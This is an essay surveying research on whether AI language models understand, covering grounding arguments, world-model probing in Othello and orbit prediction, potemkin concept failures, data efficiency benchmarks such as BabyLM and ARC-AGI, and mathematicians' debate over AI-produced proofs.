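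Mitchell and Krakauer reduce the debate to three questions. Is it a category error to speak of understanding in a system that has learned only from words appearing with other words? Do models build anything like people's mental models of things and their causes? If they don't, could an enormous store of correlations serve the same purpose? They also describe human understanding as needing little data. This gives four criteria: a connection to the world, an internal model of the subject, coherent use of concepts, and learning from little data. A system can meet some of these criteria but not others.

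### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument for the first criterion in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker wants to achieve by using it. Understanding "Open the window!" means getting from the words to the speaker's wish to have a real window opened. Text contains e but not i, so they argue that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn how the two connect.

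In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages by an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he learns to predict the replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. He manages small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, he fools her by replying, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has no useful reply, because he doesn't know what sticks or bears are. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

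As well as a definition, this argument contains a prediction that a system trained on text alone will fail a sensitive enough test, however much it reads, because people keep saying new things and it would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This prediction now looks doubtful, because a system that generalises doesn't need to memorise every reply, and nobody could have stored the 2026 proofs in advance. But the models that produced those proofs also learned from rewards, and Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. They accept that photographs or other data from outside the text could teach a model some meaning. Their argument could therefore be sound without applying to today's assistants.

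One reply is that text carries a lot of information about the world. Suppose the islanders mention that Aro is 3 km from Bel, Bel is 4 km from Cor, and Aro is 7 km from Cor. The octopus could work out that Bel lies between the other two. If he then reads that Dun is 5 km beyond Cor on the straight road from Aro, he can predict that Dun is 12 km from Aro, a distance nobody has mentioned. He has worked out the layout of the towns without seeing them, though he still couldn't point to Bel.

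How much a model's lack of sensory experience matters depends on the subject. In mathematics, the relations between objects are nearly all there is to know about them. By contrast, Mitchell and Krakauer give "tickle" as an example of a word that people connect with a sensation. A model may have read every description of a tickle and still lack what the word brings to mind for a person.

Bender and Koller also imagine a model that has read all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub but has never seen one run. They say it would be absurd to expect the model to work out a program's output. Colleagues objected that the code includes tests, such as a line requiring area(3, 4) to equal 12. Bender and Koller answer that the model's developer would have to equip it to recognise and interpret such tests. This requirement seems too strict, because ordinary training already rewards a model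 for predicting the 12, and the model can only predict results reliably for new numbers by learning what the program does.

The argument is weaker still for models that train on pictures or can act. A model that trains on captioned photographs has some of the missing pairs. One that writes a program, runs it and receives the error message gets feedback on what its words did, which the octopus never could. Bender and Koller point out that children also need this kind of contact. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and toddlers learned a new word from someone who was attending to the same object but not from a voice behind a screen. These studies are good evidence about how children learn, but a machine might learn differently.

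Under this criterion, performance also can't settle whether a model understands. Bender and Koller say that if a system trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on matched translations, they would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Their criterion is therefore useful for judging whether a model's words refer to anything, but it is a poor guide to which tasks the model will get right.

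### A model of the board

The second criterion concerns what is inside the system. Much of the early evidence came from Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board and flip each other's. In a 2023 paper, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They found that a probe, a simple program trained to read a network's internal numbers, could identify what was on each square. When they altered those numbers, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

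A probe could read the board from the network's activations, which was good evidence that learning to predict moves can lead a network to represent the board. But a probe's success can depend on how researchers describe the board, for example as black and white tiles or as the current player's tiles and the opponent's. Finding the board in a network also doesn't show that the network will use it when it learns something new.

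Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested that directly. Their idea is that a learner's guesses from a few examples reveal what it takes to be important. One of their test cases is a counter that moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first. R moves it right and L moves it left, so the sequences "R" and "R R L" both leave it on square 2. The test works like this:

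1. Train a network to predict the next move in many such sequences.
2. Give each square a label of 0 or 1 at random.
3. Train a copy of the network on a few sequences, each labelled according to the square where the counter is.
4. Have the copy label other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels and a fresh copy, many times.

A network that keeps track of the square will always give "R" and "R R L", which end on the same square, the same label, whatever that label is. The first score measures this, and the second measures whether the network treats sequences that end on different squares differently. Both are necessary because a network that gave every sequence the same label would get a perfect first score and fail the second. In this table, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The transformer is the design behind current language models, and the LSTM is an older design that reads one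 token at a time and updates a memory.

| Network | Row of squares: same state | Row of squares: different state | Othello: same state | Othello: different state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, no earlier training | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

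Learning to predict moves clearly helped the LSTM keep track of the counter. It didn't help the transformer at all on Othello, even though the trained networks' top prediction was a legal move about 90% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason. The networks tended to treat different boards as alike when they allowed exactly the same next moves. When the researchers trained one network to draw the board, it often got tiles wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. This suggests that the network had an internal model of only the part of the game that its training rewarded.

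This doesn't contradict the earlier Othello result, because a network can represent the whole board and still not use that representation in a new task. Because random labels are an odd thing to learn, Vafa and colleagues also tried more natural tasks, such as working out which colour had more tiles. Networks that scored better on the random labels generally did better on these too.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

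In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that learned to predict planets' orbits would go on to learn Isaac Newton's law of gravity. Johannes Kepler described the orbits very accurately in the early 17th century, but Newton explained them with a law that also applies to falling apples and tides.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, about 20 billion tokens of planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation it accounted for) above 0.9999. They then ran the same kind of test as before, using labels that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar states.

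Next they trained it to predict the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers had a program search for the formula that best fitted those predictions, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect. The same search found the correct law every time when they applied it to a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

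The comparison is a little unfair because a planet's orbit contains hardly any information about the planet's mass. In Newton's theory, a light planet and a heavier one can follow almost the same path around a much heavier sun. The heavier planet does pull its sun slightly off centre, but the researchers rounded positions to the nearest 0.014 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), and even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 units. A network could therefore have learned how gravity moves planets and still got the forces wrong. Its predicted forces should still have depended on distance, however, and three of the five formulas left distance out. A formula search can return a meaningless formula when the predictions are merely inaccurate, so the formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions.

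Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network did recover the law of gravity from orbits, after its designers built Newton's laws of motion into it. The assumptions built into a network partly determine what it learns from data.

The experiment shows that a model can predict almost perfectly without grasping the underlying law. It tells us less about large language models, which were trained on physics textbooks and don't have to infer the law from positions. The more useful test for them is whether they can apply a concept they can already explain.

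### Defining a concept and using it

Mitchell and Krakauer describe an early warning about tests of understanding. The language model BERT scored almost as well as people at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away many answers. When they changed the questions to remove these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in general terms how a test designed for people can mislead. An exam can include only a few of the possible questions about a concept, and it works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables (the middle line should have seven) will give the wrong definition and also write bad haikus, so one question about the definition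 is enough to reveal the mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A model might misunderstand the concept in a way that no person does, and could then pass the keystone anyway. They call this a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. The researchers then measured how often models failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

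| Task | Best model | All models | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 23.5% wrong | 27.5% wrong | 33% wrong |
| Write an example | 23% wrong | 40% wrong | 62% wrong |
| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 29% wrong | 40% wrong | 52% wrong |

The paper reports 0.55 for the first task, while this table lists 27.5%. The paper doubles the error rate because a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. A reader who takes 0.55 to mean that models got most of the examples wrong will think the error rate was twice as high as it was.

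In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines, filled in a missing line with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. A person who could explain the scheme and recognise the error would be very unlikely to make it. This resembles the gap between mature-sounding moral language and good moral judgement.

The argument's weakest point is its comparison with people. Students often recite definitions they can't use, so reciting one may not show understanding even in humans. Mancoridis and colleagues considered this and also required correct answers to some questions about examples, which made only a modest difference. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet this standard for only 60% of concepts. To show that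 their tasks weren't too hard, they gave examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but human scores on the same tasks would have been better evidence.

Some failures may also have had little to do with the concept. A model processes tokens, which don't directly represent sounds, so it could fully understand what a rhyme is and still misjudge one.

Mancoridis and colleagues also had models check their own work. In one test, a model wrote an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so in only 1.5%. In another test, models wrote questions related to ones they had answered correctly, wrote right and slightly wrong answers to them, and graded those answers. o3-mini's grades were wrong 33% of the time, compared with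 23% for GPT-4o. Across the nine models, results on the two tests had a correlation of about −0.5, so the tests probably don't measure a single ability.

The researchers describe the second result as a lower bound on the failures. That is true only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model that tries to write a wrong answer and accidentally writes a right one may still understand the concept.

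All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so these rates shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. The questions and answers are public, so newer models may have trained on them. A fair repeat would need new examples and a group of people to take the same test. If models then made no more errors of this kind than people do, they would meet the criterion, whatever was going on inside them.

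### Learning from little

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, allowing for what it already knows and how much experience it gets. By this standard, a high score counts for less if the system needed enormous amounts of practice to reach it.

A child hears tens of millions of words while learning to talk and reason. Olmo 3's pretraining text has 5.9 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. If the child has heard 50 million words, Olmo 3's text has about 88,000 times as many. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with 17 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 255,000 to 1.

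The BabyLM Challenge tests how well models can learn from about as many words as a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) reports that entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a stricter version, and compete mainly on tests of grammar. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that models may go through the text ten times with no limit on computing. A model can therefore process up to a billion words in all, while a child hears most sentences once. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word version was trained to fill in hidden words, and its developers adjusted which words to hide as training went on. The 2026 round, which Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, adds a competition in English, Dutch and Chinese.

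If a model learned good grammar from so little text, that would show that trillions of words aren't necessary for grammar, but it wouldn't show the same for reasoning. Another problem, raised in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026), is that with so little text, what a model learns depends mostly on its design and starting state. A success may therefore reveal more about those choices than about what children's language contains.

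Counting words also leaves out most of what a child receives. The eyes alone send the brain roughly a megabyte per second, or about 63 terabytes over four years at 12 waking hours a day. Olmo 3's text comes to 24 terabytes at four bytes per token. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind also learn to talk and reason. Including sensory data therefore narrows the gap between child and model, but it doesn't show that a child needs as much data as a model.

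Evolution also contributed, but it can't have supplied a library's worth of information. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, some 30,000 times less than Olmo 3's training text. It could still provide a very good starting point for learning, much as built-in laws of motion gave the network a head start on gravity.

If pretraining stands in for both evolution and childhood, it is fairer to compare how a finished model and an adult learn something new. Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are designed to do this. In the first two versions, the solver works through puzzles by inferring a rule from a few coloured grids. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024.

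The third version consists of the games with no instructions. *Schema* (2026) describes them as grids of 64 × 64 squares, in which each new level combines the game's rules into a harder puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each completed level is scored by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. If the human baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, the score is (20/40)², or 25%. The maximum for one level is 115%, so a game can reach 100% even if the model took more actions than the baseline on a few levels.

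| Test | System | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | MindsAI, 2024 | Contest | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 2025 | Contest | 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, 2026 | Contest | 91.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Tufa Labs, 2026 | Contest | 72.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize's standard set-up | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's set-up | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Developer's set-up | 100% |

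Faisal (2026) reports the 2026 contest results in *ARC Prize 2026* and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the special set-up to reach 100%. Contest entries run offline, with limited computing power and on different games, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of the companies' models.

The two GPT-6 Astra scores come from the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model keeps, while OpenAI's carried forward its reasoning. The lower score, 62.7%, is still respectable. It would mean about 26% more actions than the human baseline if the model finished every level and was equally efficient on each. The higher score may be the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning between moves. But it measures the model and its memory system together, and the model might learn less efficiently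 without that system.

With such help, the best models now learn these games in about as few actions as people do. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the score does not count thinking between actions, and the score also leaves out everything a model read or practised beforehand. These models learn from little experience if only the new game counts, but if Chollet's definition is applied strictly, the trillions of training tokens count too, and the models are far less efficient than a child.

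### Solving a problem and people's understanding of it

A model may also solve a problem without giving people any understanding, whether or not it has any itself. In September 2026, a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, 25 Fields Medal winners published a declaration about this, the text of which Tao (2026) gives in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists accept that models can solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

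They argue that the proxy used to be reliable because a person who solved a famous problem almost always had a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. An AI can now produce a solution without the new idea or the years of discussion and simplification. An extreme case would be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a computer has checked but nobody can read.

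Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn from working on a problem even when they fail. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by subtracting neighbouring cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those have differences of 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are always 6. He never got near a proof, but he understood polynomials better when he met them later. He didn't sign the letter because he thinks mathematicians differ in what they value. Some want understanding mainly as a way to solve problems, and he doesn't consider them wrong.

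Two other replies appeared in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but says universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they haven't fully digested. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb.

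Nguyen's example shows that mathematicians can use a proof that no one person understands completely. But people wrote that proof, so somebody understood each part of it at the time. Nobody has yet understood most of the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis, even piecemeal.

Mathematicians could learn something about both kinds of understanding by questioning the model about its proof. They could ask for theproof's main idea, an assumption it doesn't need, and an easier theorem the same method would prove, and then check the answers. Good answers would be evidence that the model can use the proof's concepts coherently, and would give people some of the understanding the proof doesn't provide.
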